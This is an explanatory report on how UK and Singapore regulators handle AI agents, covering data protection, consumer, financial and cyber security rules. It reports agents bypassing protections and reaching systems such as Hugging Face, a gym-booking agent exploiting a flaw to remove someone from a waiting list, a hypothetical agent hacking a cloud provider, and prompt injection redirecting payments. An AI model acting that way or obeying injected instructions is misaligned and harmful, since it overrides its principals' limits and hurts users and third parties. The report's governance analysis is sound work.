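The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, also sees a risk that agents with memory lasting beyond a task will retain and use personal data in unexpected ways, according to Mondaq's *Approaches of Turkish and International Authorities to Agentic AI*. It favours flexible rules because agents' future capabilities are hard to predict. The ICO is working on agents with other countries' regulators through a G7 working group on emerging technologies.

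### Can a company keep full logs and still delete data?

Privacy regulators want agents to retain less information, which can conflict with cyber security agencies' calls for more logging. For the property company, the detailed log that the six agencies recommend would duplicate much of the inbox, including the message about the wheelchair.

Privacy regulators need logs too, because an applicant cannot contest a rejection if nobody can reconstruct how it was made. The ICO has asked for evidence on structured logs that record which agent took each action and reveal any later changes. Such logs are hard to reconcile with the right to erasure, because deleting an applicant's details changes the log.

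One solution is to log that the agent opened message 4,182 and then declined a viewing, but leave the text of the message in the mailbox, where the company can delete it. Investigators could then lose the exact wording, which they would need if the message contained a prompt injection. The company could instead keep the full text for a few weeks and only the outline after that, and limit access to the people who investigate incidents. How long to keep the full text is a judgement call, because organisations often discover an attack late.

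The AEPD's measures are easier to apply to memory. Keeping memory in separate compartments would stop the agent from using what it learned about an applicant when it does other work for the manager. Cleaning would remove the reference to the former partner's debts, and a retention period would require the rest to be deleted some time after the company lets the flat.

### The ICO's enquiries and call for evidence

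On 8 October the ICO announced the results of two years spent scrutinising AI developers and said it was turning to agents. Ten companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had changed or promised to change how they handle personal data. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that the changes include clearer information, stronger ways for people to exercise their rights and tougher checks on safeguards. An eleventh company, xAI, was part of the programme until the ICO opened a formal investigation into its Grok chatbot.

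The ICO also made enquiries to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments of agents. It cited reports that agents had bypassed protections, used unauthorised channels and reached outside systems such as Hugging Face. Stan reports no finding that any of the four broke the law.

Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". This is easy to apply to the property company, which chose to give its agent an inbox. It is harder to apply to the Hugging Face incident, because a controller is whoever decides why and how to use personal data, and OpenAI did not decide to take anything from Hugging Face. OpenAI could argue that it was not the controller of any personal data its agents obtained. The ICO could answer that OpenAI set the agents' goal, gave them their tools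 and was responsible for containing them. The ICO's position is stronger, because under OpenAI's argument, a company with less control over its agents would have fewer duties.

The third part of the announcement was a call for evidence, open until 20 November. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page document that sets out the ICO's current reading of the law as well as its questions. *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the document makes 30 requests for evidence under six themes. Transparency has eight, including one on whether an agent should give people a summary after each task. Security, accountability and automated decisions have five each, lawful processing has four, and fairness and purpose limitation share three.

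One request is about what developers should tell deployers so that everyone can work out who is the controller and who is a processor. Another is about how companies justify using personal data to train "orchestrator" models, which plan a task and assign parts of it to other agents. Surprisingly few questions cover purpose limitation, given that an agent that can take on almost any task strains that principle more than most others.

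The answers will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The code will carry more weight than ordinary guidance because the ICO takes a statutory code into account when it enforces the law. In May the ICO (2026) also promised dedicated guidance on agents during 2026/27, but neither the code nor the guidance has been published yet.

The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, examines agents that plan and buy online advertising. It concludes that they "don't create a new set of data protection requirements", but may change how organisations need to apply the existing ones. The ICO also wants companies to obtain evidence from their suppliers about data sources, purposes and controls, and not to rely on labels or contractual promises alone. By that standard, the property company should ask to see how its supplier deletes an applicant's data, and not rely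 only on a badge on the supplier's website.

### Is the existing law enough?

The ICO's conclusion about advertising does not imply that existing law works well for agents, since a rule can apply to a new technology and still be very hard to follow. The ICO acknowledges this for the models that agents run on. Stan reports that the ICO thinks current training practices make it difficult for developers to comply with UK data protection law, and that it has raised the problem with the government. Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, reports that the ICO also accepts that nobody has settled how a person can have her details removed from a model that has already learned from them.

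This admission affects developers more than the property company. An agent reads an email as input, and the email becomes part of the model only if somebody later uses it for training. The company can therefore delete an applicant's data from its own systems even if it cannot change the model. But the company is still building on a product whose developer may have trouble complying with the law, and it has no way to check whether the developer complies.

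Businesses complain mostly about uncertainty. In July the UK Government's *Data regulation in the age of AI and other data‑intensive technologies* (2026) reported that organisations had difficulty with legal bases for large-scale data use, data minimisation, purpose limitation, individual rights and the division of roles in supply chains. The government said that agents "highlight tensions with our existing data regulation" and asked whether the definitions of controller and processor would remain suitable. It is considering options from further guidance to fundamental reform. It also wants the UK to adopt AI faster than any other G7 economy, which gives it a motive to see strict rules as obstacles. However, it also asked about gaps in protection.

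The opposite concern is that people are losing protection just as agents make more decisions about them. Howes Percival argues that agents make principles such as data minimisation and accountability harder to apply, and that their autonomy makes the UK's relaxed rules on automated decisions matter more. The French note gives this concern some support, since CNIL sees tension between agents and basic GDPR principles even without relaxed rules.

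Both complaints have some merit, but they concern different parts of the law. The principles work fairly well. In the property company's case, they lead to sensible results, such as narrow access, short memory and a real person to review rejections. Clearer guidance would address much of the business complaint without weakening anyone's rights. The ICO concedes that "policy alone can't address many of the challenges", and that organisations also need technical solutions.

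The division of responsibility is a better candidate for reform. The law is written as if a controller instructs its processor, but a small company usually accepts its supplier's standard terms and cannot inspect the product. Cloud computing had already created this problem, and agents make it worse because they can choose further services while they work. A developer that sells software but never handles its customers' data may be neither a controller nor a processor. If so, the GDPR does not require it to build in deletion, separate memory or usable logs. The ICO can recommend those features in its guidance, but only legislation could require such a developer to provide them.

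## What do UK consumer and financial regulators expect of agents?

On 30 October 2026, four British regulators published a joint statement on personal AI agents, which act for individual consumers, for example by shopping, switching contracts or managing money. The four are the ICO; the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer and competition law; the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA); and Ofcom, which regulates communications and online safety. They work together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF).

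DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) describes the four regulators' current work, their plans to collaborate as agents spread, and how existing law applies. The statement creates no new duties, so a company that ignores it risks a penalty only if it breaks a law the regulators already enforce.

On 16 November the regulators wrote to the Chancellor and three other ministers about what they expect of companies launching such agents (DRCF, 2026). They want companies to approach them before launch, and complained that engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators" (quoted in Loosemore, 2026). In *Latest Agentic Score*, Tom Loosemore, who helped to found the UK's Government Digital Service, gives Meta's Muse as an example of these agents.

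### A company answers for its agent as for an employee

The CMA had already published a research paper, *Agentic AI and consumers*, on 9 March, along with guidance for businesses. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) states that a business is responsible for what an agent does "in the same way" as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. If a shop's agent wrongly tells a customer that she cannot return a faulty kettle, the shop has misled her just as if a sales assistant had said it.

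The UK approach is simpler than the EU's AI Act, which divides duties among the model's developer, the agent's provider and the deployer. The customer does not need to find out whose software she was talking to. The shop can try to recover its losses from the supplier, but only if their contract allows it.

The guidance is advice, but the consumer law behind it is binding. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the CMA can decide for itself that a company broke consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, compared with a maximum of 4% under data protection law. Previously the CMA had to go to court. The company may also have to compensate customers. HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026) notes that these powers cover agents' conduct in the same way as humans'.

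One of the CMA's examples is an agent that processes refunds but sometimes overlooks the shop's extended returns policy. Someone with suitable experience should regularly review the agent's exchanges with customers, and the shop should quickly refine the prompts or workflow if it finds a problem. Acting quickly matters most when an agent deals with many people or with vulnerable customers.

The CMA calls regular review keeping a "human in the loop", but it is closer to what the NCSC calls "on the loop", because nobody approves each refund. The agent will therefore wrongly refuse some refunds before a reviewer notices, and the shop needs a way to find and correct those cases. Better prompts may not be enough to prevent these errors. A few lines of ordinary code that check the purchase date against the returns policy would be more dependable.

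The CMA is less strict than the EU about disclosure. It says a business should tell customers they are dealing with AI if this might affect their decisions, whereas the AI Act requires disclosure unless the use of AI is obvious. A British shop could probably leave a parcel-tracking agent unlabelled, but not one that poses as a human mattress expert.

### Whose interests does a shopping agent serve?

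Biased advice is harder to detect than a wrong answer about refunds. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI and consumer markets*, the CMA is concerned that companies might design agents, or have commercial reasons to design them, to steer users towards outcomes that benefit the company. For example, an agent that switches its user's energy contract might consider only the three suppliers that pay commission. The user might save £60, unaware that a fourth supplier would have saved her £200. A comparison website would at least have shown her a list. Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI* describes the wider problem as an erosion of consumer agency, in which people delegate purchases in ways they can no longer easily scrutinise.

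The CMA's guidance comes closest to addressing this problem in its example of a deal-comparison service. The company should prominently disclose how much of the market its agent searched, how it ranks the results and what links it has with suppliers. This works well when the user reads the results before choosing, but less well when the agent switches contracts automatically, because the user may have seen the disclosure only once, when she signed up a year earlier.

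The law is also less settled for an agent that shops on a consumer's behalf than for a shop's own agent. CMS's *AI shopping agents* calls the answers to whether and how UK consumer law applies "uncertain and untested". If a consumer's agent orders forty boxes of dishwasher tablets instead of four, the shop has done nothing wrong, but the consumer can normally cancel an online order within 14 days. That right does not cover a hotel room or a train ticket for a fixed date, and travel is one of the tasks people are most likely to delegate. If the agent books the wrong date, the consumer would have to claim against the agent's provider.

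Agents that set prices raise a question of competition law. Two online shops might each tell an agent to maximise profit. Each agent learns that the other matches any price cut within minutes, so neither has a reason to cut, and customers pay more. Reed Smith calls this "agentic collusion", and Greenberg Traurig notes that the CMA sees this risk even when the people behind the agents have not explicitly agreed to collude.

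If the agents exchanged messages about future prices, the CMA would probably have a good case against both shops. The case would be much weaker if they only watched each other's public prices, because competition law prohibits agreements and coordinated practices but lets a company take its rivals' prices into account. Comparing the agents to employees does not strengthen the case, since two human managers could lawfully do the same, only more slowly.

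### When does a savings agent need authorisation?

The FCA followed on 24 November with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. In the UK, it is a criminal offence for a company to carry on certain financial activities without authorisation. The FCA warned that some personal agents will need authorisation at launch and that others will come to need it later. According to Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, an agent needs authorisation when it moves from giving information to acting.

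That rule of thumb is useful, but the legal boundary is less clear-cut. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) lists payment services, financial promotions, "authorised information services", credit broking and financial advice among the activities that may need authorisation. The table applies that list and the general law behind it to a technology company whose agent looks after a customer's savings.

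| What the agent does | Does the company probably need authorisation? |
|---|---|
| Explains savings accounts and lists published interest rates | No, although paid promotion of a bank's account may fall under the rules on financial promotions |
| Reads the balance of her current account at her bank | Yes, or at least registration, because this is an account information service |
| Recommends a particular cash savings account | Usually not, because the rules on investment advice do not cover ordinary deposits |
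| Instructs her bank to move £2,000 into the savings account | Yes, because this is a payment service |
| Recommends a particular investment fund | Yes, because this is regulated advice |
| Buys and sells funds for her at its own discretion | Yes, because this is investment management |

The agent can therefore come under regulation just by reading a balance, before it moves any money. The transfer is still the most important step, because the customer can then lose money without doing anything herself.

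Asking the customer to approve each transfer would make the agent safer, but the company would still need authorisation to initiate payments. Authorisation depends on the activity, not on how independently the software performs it. By contrast, *The Future of Agentic AI*, a March 2026 discussion paper from the DRCF, uses a five-level scale of autonomy that, according to Ashurst, runs from "tool" through "assistant" and "operator" to two largely theoretical levels. Companies have asked for rules tied to such levels.

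Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) explains that a company may have to reassess its legal position as it extends a product. If the savings app only lists rates at first and later adds a "move it for me" button, the button changes its legal status. A general-purpose agent is harder to classify because, if it can use a web browser, it may be able to log in to a bank and make a transfer even though its developer never advertised this. Calling the developer a technology provider does not settle the matter, since the FCA says Parliament sets the boundary.

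The FCA also acknowledges that a language model's use of personal context can complicate the legal questions. A list of five investment funds is general information, but it may look like a personal recommendation if the model's context includes the customer's income and the fact that she is saving for a wedding.

### Who has consented when an agent pays?

According to Albu, the FCA wants firms to be able to recognise a customer's agent, check what the customer has agreed to and how much authority the agent has, and help the customer when a transaction goes wrong. Firms should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs or that come from a digital wallet it controls, and what liabilities this could create. If a bank refused these payments, customers might give their agents their passwords, and the bank would find it harder to tell whether an instruction came from the customer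 or the agent.

Business Quarter reports that the FCA's advice to consumers describes several ways to give an agent authority, including approving each transaction and letting the agent work within preset limits. Both can fit the Payment Services Regulations 2017, which treat a payment as authorised if the payer consented to it or to a series of payments that includes it. If the payer did not consent, their bank must normally refund them.

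A saver might allow her agent to move up to £2,000 a month, and only between her own accounts. If it moves £2,000 to one of her accounts with a lower interest rate, she has probably consented to the payment, so any complaint is against the agent's provider. If it moves £5,000, she can argue that she never consented, even though the bank received what looked like a valid instruction.

Prompt injection makes a customer's right to a refund less clear. A hidden instruction on a web page could cause her agent to send £1,500 to a fraudster. She did not agree to that payment, so she has a good argument for a refund, but the bank might answer that she was grossly negligent in giving the agent access. UK rules also require payment firms to reimburse many customers whom fraudsters trick into sending money, but it is uncertain whether those rules would apply when the fraudster tricked the agent rather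 than the customer.

Preset limits are much more useful if the bank enforces them. If the bank gave the agent a credential that allowed only transfers between the saver's own accounts, the fraudulent payment would fail whatever instructions the agent read on the web page. Standards for such credentials are still being developed.

### What does the Consumer Duty add?

The Consumer Duty is a set of binding FCA rules for firms that serve retail customers. These firms must avoid causing foreseeable harm, give customers the information they need and support them in pursuing their financial objectives. A bank could breach the duty even if its own agent followed a customer's instructions exactly. For example, the agent might move her money into a one-year account for a slightly better rate a week before her rent is due, when the bank could have foreseen the harm from her past payments.

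A bank cannot pass this responsibility to the company that supplied its AI. Stan reports that senior managers are accountable for the models in their areas. Albu adds that firms have to show they understand a system's autonomy, its risks and the controls needed "in real time and in stress situations". One such situation would be a rumour that causes thousands of savings agents to withdraw money from the same bank within minutes, even though each agent might be acting sensibly for its own customer.

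AI providers should also give clear and consistent disclaimers about the limits of the financial information their models produce, and back those disclaimers with operational safeguards. The safeguards matter more, because a disclaimer does little to help a customer after her agent has moved her money.

On 30 November the FCA said that agents need clear limits to protect consumers, and gave firms examples of good and poor practice (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*). It also offers help with testing through its AI Lab and plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with companies and policymakers, but has not set a date for the sprint.

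### Should the UK rely on existing law?

The FCA has said it does "not plan to introduce extra regulations for AI". It prefers broad principles because detailed rules could quickly become outdated, and it believes existing frameworks already reduce many of the risks. UK Finance (2025) also argued that new regulation and guidance should not come "prematurely". It is the banking industry's trade association, and its members would bear much of the cost of new rules. In DRCF's *Maximising Consumer Interests in AI*, Karen Croxson, the CMA's chief data, technology and insight officer, says that using AI does not change a company's legal obligations.

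Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, led a review of how AI could change retail financial services. The FCA commissioned the review because it expects firms and consumers to delegate more financial decisions to AI. Accounts of its July 2026 result differ. PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026) presented it as a call for tougher rules. Freshfields (2026), a law firm, reported that none of the review's seven priority recommendations called for AI-specific regulation or wholesale reform. The FCA's reliance on existing rules in November fits Freshfields's account better.

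Speed is the best argument for this approach. The CMA could issue guidance in March with the power to fine already in place, while the AI Act's high-risk rules, which the EU adopted in 2024, do not start until December 2027. Some evidence also suggests a commercial benefit. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reported that British banks were ahead of European rivals in trying out agents for customer-facing tasks, partly because the FCA lets firms test AI under its supervision. It also said that the AI Act had created uncertainty about agents in finance.

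Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* argues that one agent can fall under data protection, competition, financial services and online safety law at the same time, which sector-based regulation "was not built to address". A savings agent might read its user's emails to find her bills, earn commission on the account it recommends and then move the money. This would concern the ICO, the CMA and the FCA, but none of them would be responsible for the whole agent.

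The regulators' own forum has made a similar criticism. In April, DRCF (2026) published a post on lessons from a programme of discussions with companies developing agents. MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026) reports that, according to the post, agents are outpacing oversight and making liability, consent and user control less clear. Companies asked the regulators to coordinate, and the October statement partly responds to that request. Better coordination should reduce contradictory advice, but it does not give regulators new powers.

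Ofcom's position is the least developed of the four. It signed the joint statement and the letter, but its own AI research of 24 November, *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), is about AI companions, which people use for conversation. An agent that searches many websites for its user might count as a search service under the Online Safety Act, but that would not help a user whose agent made a bad purchase.

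A more serious gap is that technology companies can influence financial decisions without needing authorisation. Freeths' *FCA's Mills Review* reports that AI systems may come between consumers and financial firms, giving an advantage to whoever controls the customer interface and the data. A company whose agent only recommends cash accounts and links to the bank's website may stay outside the FCA's rules. The Consumer Duty would then apply to the bank, which had no part in the recommendation, but not to the company that made it. Consumer law would still prohibit the company from misleading customers, but the company would not have to support their financial objectives, and they might not be able to take a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

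There is therefore a good case for relying on existing law for agents that banks and shops run themselves, but a weaker one for personal agents that technology companies offer. The FCA can explain which activities it regulates, but only the government and Parliament can change which activities those are.

Loosemore points out that people will also use personal agents to deal with the state. He knows of no published government position on this, and the four regulators are not well placed to fill the gap. A bank customer who gets poor service can switch banks, but somebody whose agent makes a mistake in a benefits claim has no other benefits office to go to. He argues that rules for agents in public services should not simply follow those for shopping, and that if ministers wait, technology companies will set the terms.

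## How does Singapore's framework limit and supervise agents?

While the UK's regulators have mostly explained how existing law applies to agents, Singapore started with a practical guide for any organisation that wants to use them. On 22 January 2026, its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which promotes and regulates the digital industries, published the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. A scholarly comparison, *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), describes the framework as the world's first governance model specifically for agents.

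IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. Its four parts cover assessing and limiting risks, making people accountable, applying technical controls, and helping users act responsibly. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May, after comments from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June.

The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain accountable under existing law when they act through agents. IMDA's discussion paper *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) gives data protection and consumer protection laws as examples. Issues in Science and Technology's *Where Is Singapore's AI Regulation Headed?* notes that Singapore has no laws specifically on AI. Tech for Good Institute's *Assurance as Infrastructure* suggests that voluntary guidance such as this framework may become "de facto requirements"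 through procurement, insurance and companies' checks on their suppliers.

### Deciding what an agent may do

IMDA distinguishes an agent's "action-space", meaning what its tools and permissions allow it to do, from its autonomy, meaning how freely it decides what to do. An agent that searches every file without asking but cannot change any has a lot of autonomy and a small action-space.

IMDA then lists factors that make a use riskier by making mistakes more harmful or more likely. The third column of the table below shows how they apply to the retailer.

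| Factor | What it increases | A riskier version of the stock agent |
|---|---|---|
| Low tolerance for error | Harm | It orders made-to-measure kitchens, where one wrong size ruins the job |
| Sensitive data | Harm | It reads customers' addresses and remembers them between sessions |
| Wide scope of action | Harm | It controls a whole computer instead of one ordering form |
| Irreversible actions | Harm | It places binding orders instead of drafting them |
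| Access to outside systems | Both | It browses suppliers' websites, which may contain hidden instructions |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | It chooses its own steps instead of following a set procedure |
| Complex task | Likelihood | It forecasts next year's demand as well as counting stock |
| Outside provider | Likelihood | A vendor runs it and reveals little about how it works |
| Complex system | Likelihood | It makes decisions jointly with several other agents |

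IMDA sets no scores or thresholds, so two companies could assess the same agent differently. In one case IMDA published, Dayos, which sells business automation software, devised its own scoring before using an agent for its internal IT help desk. It scored each type of request by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer and needs an engineer's approval for 30%. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

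Dayos puts password resets in the first group because it considers them fully reversible, which is questionable. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, Dayos can change the password again but cannot undo what the impostor did in the meantime. A reviewer later audits only a sample of the agent's decisions. A company that copies this method should ask whether it can reverse the consequences of an action as well as the action itself.

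Once the retailer has chosen a suitable use, it should apply least privilege. IMDA also recommends fixed procedures, isolated environments for risky work such as running code, and a way to take a faulty agent offline. Like the NCSC, it advises against relying on instructions in a prompt. If the retailer wants to buy only from known suppliers, for example, its ordering tool should reject all others.

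Like the six cyber security agencies, IMDA recommends giving each agent its own verifiable identity and keeping a central register. The register should link each agent to a person, a department or a supervising agent. Employees should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have, so a buyer with a limit of S$5,000 could not let her agent spend S$50,000. IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems work poorly when one agent serves several people with different permissions, or creates further agents.

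AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026) reports that IMDA is exploring with Google, Cloudflare and two other companies whether the Domain Name System, which translates website names into network addresses, could help identify agents. The central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, is developing a system to check an agent's identity and authority before a transaction goes through. A member of parliament has proposed a national registry of agents, but the government is still assessing whether Singapore needs one.

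### Approvals and automation bias

IMDA accepts that people cannot continuously watch everything that agents do. It recommends requiring human approval at selected checkpoints:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or anything that may create legal liability
- irreversible actions, such as making a payment or permanently deleting data
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
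- actions that users have chosen to control, such as purchases above a certain amount

The third checkpoint is especially useful for the retailer. An order for 400 chairs may be within the agent's permissions, but if the usual order is 40, a person should look at it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites the same four categories and calls it a central challenge for governance to keep human control meaningful as agents gain autonomy.

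Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear. The approver may need to edit a complicated plan rather than just accept or reject it. For a high-risk action, IMDA suggests requiring written reasons. If nobody is available to approve an action, the system should refuse it by default.

These checkpoints are less effective when the approver stops paying attention. Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially one that has usually been right. A reliable agent's rare mistakes can therefore be harder to catch than a poor agent's frequent ones.

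Version 1.5 added ways to detect automation bias. Companies can track how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to respond. A buyer who approves every order within two seconds, for example, is probably not reading them. Companies can also look for individual approvers whose decisions differ markedly from those of their colleagues.

A low rejection rate is harder to interpret, because it could mean the buyer is careless or the agent is good. The retailer could find out which by occasionally inserting an order with a known mistake and seeing whether the buyer notices. IMDA does not list this test, although it would measure attention more directly than either indicator IMDA does list.

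Tencent's case shows how a company can reduce the number of approvals. Its coding assistant, CodeBuddy, can read files without approval but needs it to change files, run commands or make network requests. It explains complex commands in plain language. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a command can be permanent for a project. An engineer who approves a command carelessly may therefore approve every later use of it in that project. CodeBuddy can require approval again if a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious, but this second check helps only if CodeBuddy detects the problem.

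IMDA also wants organisations to decide who is responsible for what. In its example, senior leaders define the permitted uses, product teams build and test the agent, security teams set the basic protections, and users follow the rules and report faults. When an outside company supplies the agent, the contract should cover security, performance and data protection. The customer should also ask for features such as logs of the agent's actions and keys with limited access. If the supplier cannot provide them, IMDA advises looking for an alternative or restricting what the agent can reach.

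The pharmaceutical company MSD by default confines the agents built into purchased software to that software, so they cannot act freely across MSD's other systems. A small company without MSD's bargaining power could adopt the same approach, because the rule does not require the supplier to reveal anything.

### Testing, release and monitoring

Before release, the retailer should test whether the agent completes its task, follows company policy, uses the right tools correctly and handles errors, such as a supplier's website being down. IMDA wants testers to examine the whole sequence of steps, not only the final order, and to repeat each test because an agent's behaviour varies between runs.

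One of the framework's most useful case studies, because it describes failures, covers tests that IMDA, two other Singapore agencies and Google ran on agents that operate a computer through its screen. One agent, which helped people apply for social assistance, included personal details that the application did not need in a significant number of cases. In its recorded reasoning, it sometimes treated the details as relevant and sometimes assumed that it had to pass on everything it knew. Another agent, which tested chatbots, sometimes visited arbitrary web addresses when a malicious chatbot told it to.

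The framework gives only general advice on testing, so IMDA followed it with a starter kit on 14 October. According to *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026), the kit helps companies design tests, analyse logs and check that safeguards work. It covers both whether the agent's result was right and how the agent reached it. More than 20 companies that deploy or test agents contributed to it.

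IMDA recommends releasing an agent in stages, because testing cannot cover every situation. A company can start by limiting the agent to trained users, approved tools or low-risk systems. After release, it should set alerts for events such as attempts at unauthorised access or too many repeated tool calls. A serious alert should pause the agent until a person has reviewed the alert, while a minor one can wait for a scheduled review. Nobody should be able to delete the records of an agent's failures.

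Version 1.5 also added advice on managing changes. A new model or greater autonomy may require a full review, while small refinements to a prompt may need only a light one. Lighter reviews save work, but changing even a few words in a prompt can considerably alter an agent's behaviour. If the retailer changes "order when stock is low" to "never run out of stock", it should repeat its tests.

### What users need to know

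IMDA distinguishes people who deal with an organisation's agent from those who use one in their own work. A supplier's employee who receives a message from the stock agent belongs to the first group. She should know that she is dealing with an agent, what it is authorised to do, how it uses her data and which person to contact if something goes wrong.

IMDA also suggests that organisations could ask such users to double-check everything an agent tells them. This asks too much of them, since a customer who asks an agent about a returns policy often has no other convenient source. A company should not rely on such a request to avoid responsibility. When IMDA launched the framework, the digital minister, Josephine Teo, stressed that consumer protection law still applies however a company provides its service (Young, 2026, *Singapore unveils new framework to rein in risks of autonomous AI agents*).

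The retailer's own buyers need training in how to instruct the agent and recognise its common failures. They also need to keep their ordering skills. If the agent handles all routine orders, new buyers may never learn to place one, and the company will struggle when the agent is unavailable. This also weakens oversight, because a buyer who has never planned an order will find it hard to judge the agent's plan.

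### What happens when several agents interact?

Version 1.5 has a new section on the risks of systems with several agents. Suppose the retailer adds agents for pricing, refunds and fraud prevention. Like the six cyber security agencies, IMDA warns that one agent's invented figure can mislead the others. Agents may also interpret the same request differently or pursue conflicting goals. The refund agent might try to settle a complaint quickly while the fraud agent blocks the payment.

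IMDA also shares the CMA's concern about pricing agents that collude without being told to. Another problem is "agent sprawl", in which a company creates so many agents that nobody keeps track of them. IMDA's main remedy for sprawl is the central register of identities.

To limit the other risks, IMDA recommends restricting shared memory and having agents exchange structured messages instead of free text. A message with separate fields for product and quantity leaves less room for a hidden instruction, but the quantity could still be wrong. Companies should therefore also test their agents together, including cases where an attacker controls one of them.

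Using several agents also improves security, because each can have narrower permissions. In a case study on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA advises against creating one "all-powerful" agent. Following this advice reduces the damage any single agent can do, but makes the system harder to predict. IMDA acknowledges that researchers are still studying how far groups of agents create new kinds of risk. The problem is greatest when the agents belong to different organisations, since a retailer, for example, cannot inspect or properly test its suppliers' agents.

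### How GovTech introduced coding agents

GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services, provided one of the most detailed cases in the framework. It tested its coding assistants for risks such as manipulation and invented information, then added controls. It gave its staff Windsurf and GitHub Copilot in October 2025 and Claude Code in April 2026.

In the first phase, GovTech let only its own employees use the agents, because it could train its employees more easily than developers across the whole government. It limited the agents to systems that were not critical infrastructure and had lower levels of data access. It also barred them from connecting to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections.

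During this phase, GovTech prepared for wider use by setting up central logging and trying out a way for agents to reach approved MCP servers from inside a sandbox. Its testers attacked these protections to look for weaknesses. The second phase, which was beginning when IMDA published version 1.5, extends the agents to developers in other agencies and later to outside contractors. The agents connect first to Figma, a design program, and then to other tools according to demand and risk.

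GovTech also changed its controls in response to experience. Developers found it tiring to approve every command, so GovTech let them choose sandboxes in which an agent can run some commands without asking. Its own arrangement for MCP connections proved cumbersome, so it switched to the sandboxes built into the coding tools and, where available, a connection service from Cloudflare. Both changes make the agents easier to use but increase GovTech's dependence on other companies' sandboxes.

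The case shows that a large public body could introduce agents gradually and still expand their use within months. It also supports IMDA's warning about approval fatigue. But it does not show that the staged release prevented any harm, because GovTech gives no figures for incidents, blocked actions or the results of its simulated attacks, and does not compare its approach with a faster release.

The other cases have similar limits because organisations describe their own deployments. IMDA invites them to submit "practical examples of responsible deployment", so a company whose agent deleted a customer database is unlikely to submit a case. The most precise figures are about savings. Dayos cut its annual licence costs by $121,000, and Cyber Sierra, which sells compliance software, reduced a task of more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. Neither company reports how often its agent made a mistake.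 The cases are therefore more useful as a source of ideas than as evidence that the framework works.

Outside testing could provide better evidence. Chee reports that the AI Verify Foundation, an IMDA subsidiary, accredited its first five testing companies in October. IMDA thanks four of them (AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore and Resaro) for helping with the framework. They may be good at finding faults in a client's agent, but somebody less involved should assess whether the framework itself reduces harm.

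### Separate guidance on cyber security

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) published its final guidance on agents, *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), on 17 June, after a public consultation from October to December 2025. The guidance is a voluntary addendum to the agency's 2024 guidelines on securing AI systems. Its examples include coding assistants, fraud detection and the registration of new clients.

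Baker McKenzie's *Singapore CSA's Addendum on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) explains that CSA sees two main risks. An agent may take unintended or harmful "rogue actions", or an attacker may manipulate it into revealing sensitive data. Organisations should assess how autonomous the system is, work out where an attacker could interfere, identify the risks that come with the agent's capabilities, and then choose controls. The addendum does not cover fairness or criminals' use of AI for attacks and scams.

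IMDA refers readers to CSA's draft for taint tracing, a method of following untrusted data through a system. Suppose a bank's agent reads documents that new clients upload. The bank would mark each document as untrusted and trace where its contents go. If text from a document can reach the tool that approves accounts, a hidden instruction might get an account approved, so the bank needs a check in between. The method is more specific than most of the six cyber security agencies' advice, and an organisation can use it to find where a control would help most.

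### Who is liable if the safeguards fail?

IMDA's framework holds people accountable for agents but does not settle who should pay for damage they cause. In January, Teo said it was "too early" to decide how to assign liability when an agent makes a mistake, according to Young. IMDA then discussed the question with more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community. Its discussion paper, published in May, reports that most of them thought contract and negligence law could deal with many cases. They also expected claimants to have serious difficulty proving what went wrong and whose fault it was.

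Access Partnership's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* (2026) describes the group's hypothetical case, in which a user tells a personal agent to sign her up for a class at midnight. When the usual route is blocked, the agent breaks into a cloud provider's servers. If the provider has no contract with the user or the agent's developer, it would have to show that one of them was careless and that the damage was reasonably foreseeable. Strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, would make the claim easier, but the group worried that it could leave companies with open-ended liability.

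A milder version of this case has since happened. Chee reports that an agent booking a gym class in Australia found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. Now that such incidents are public, it should be harder for a company to argue that it could not have foreseen them.

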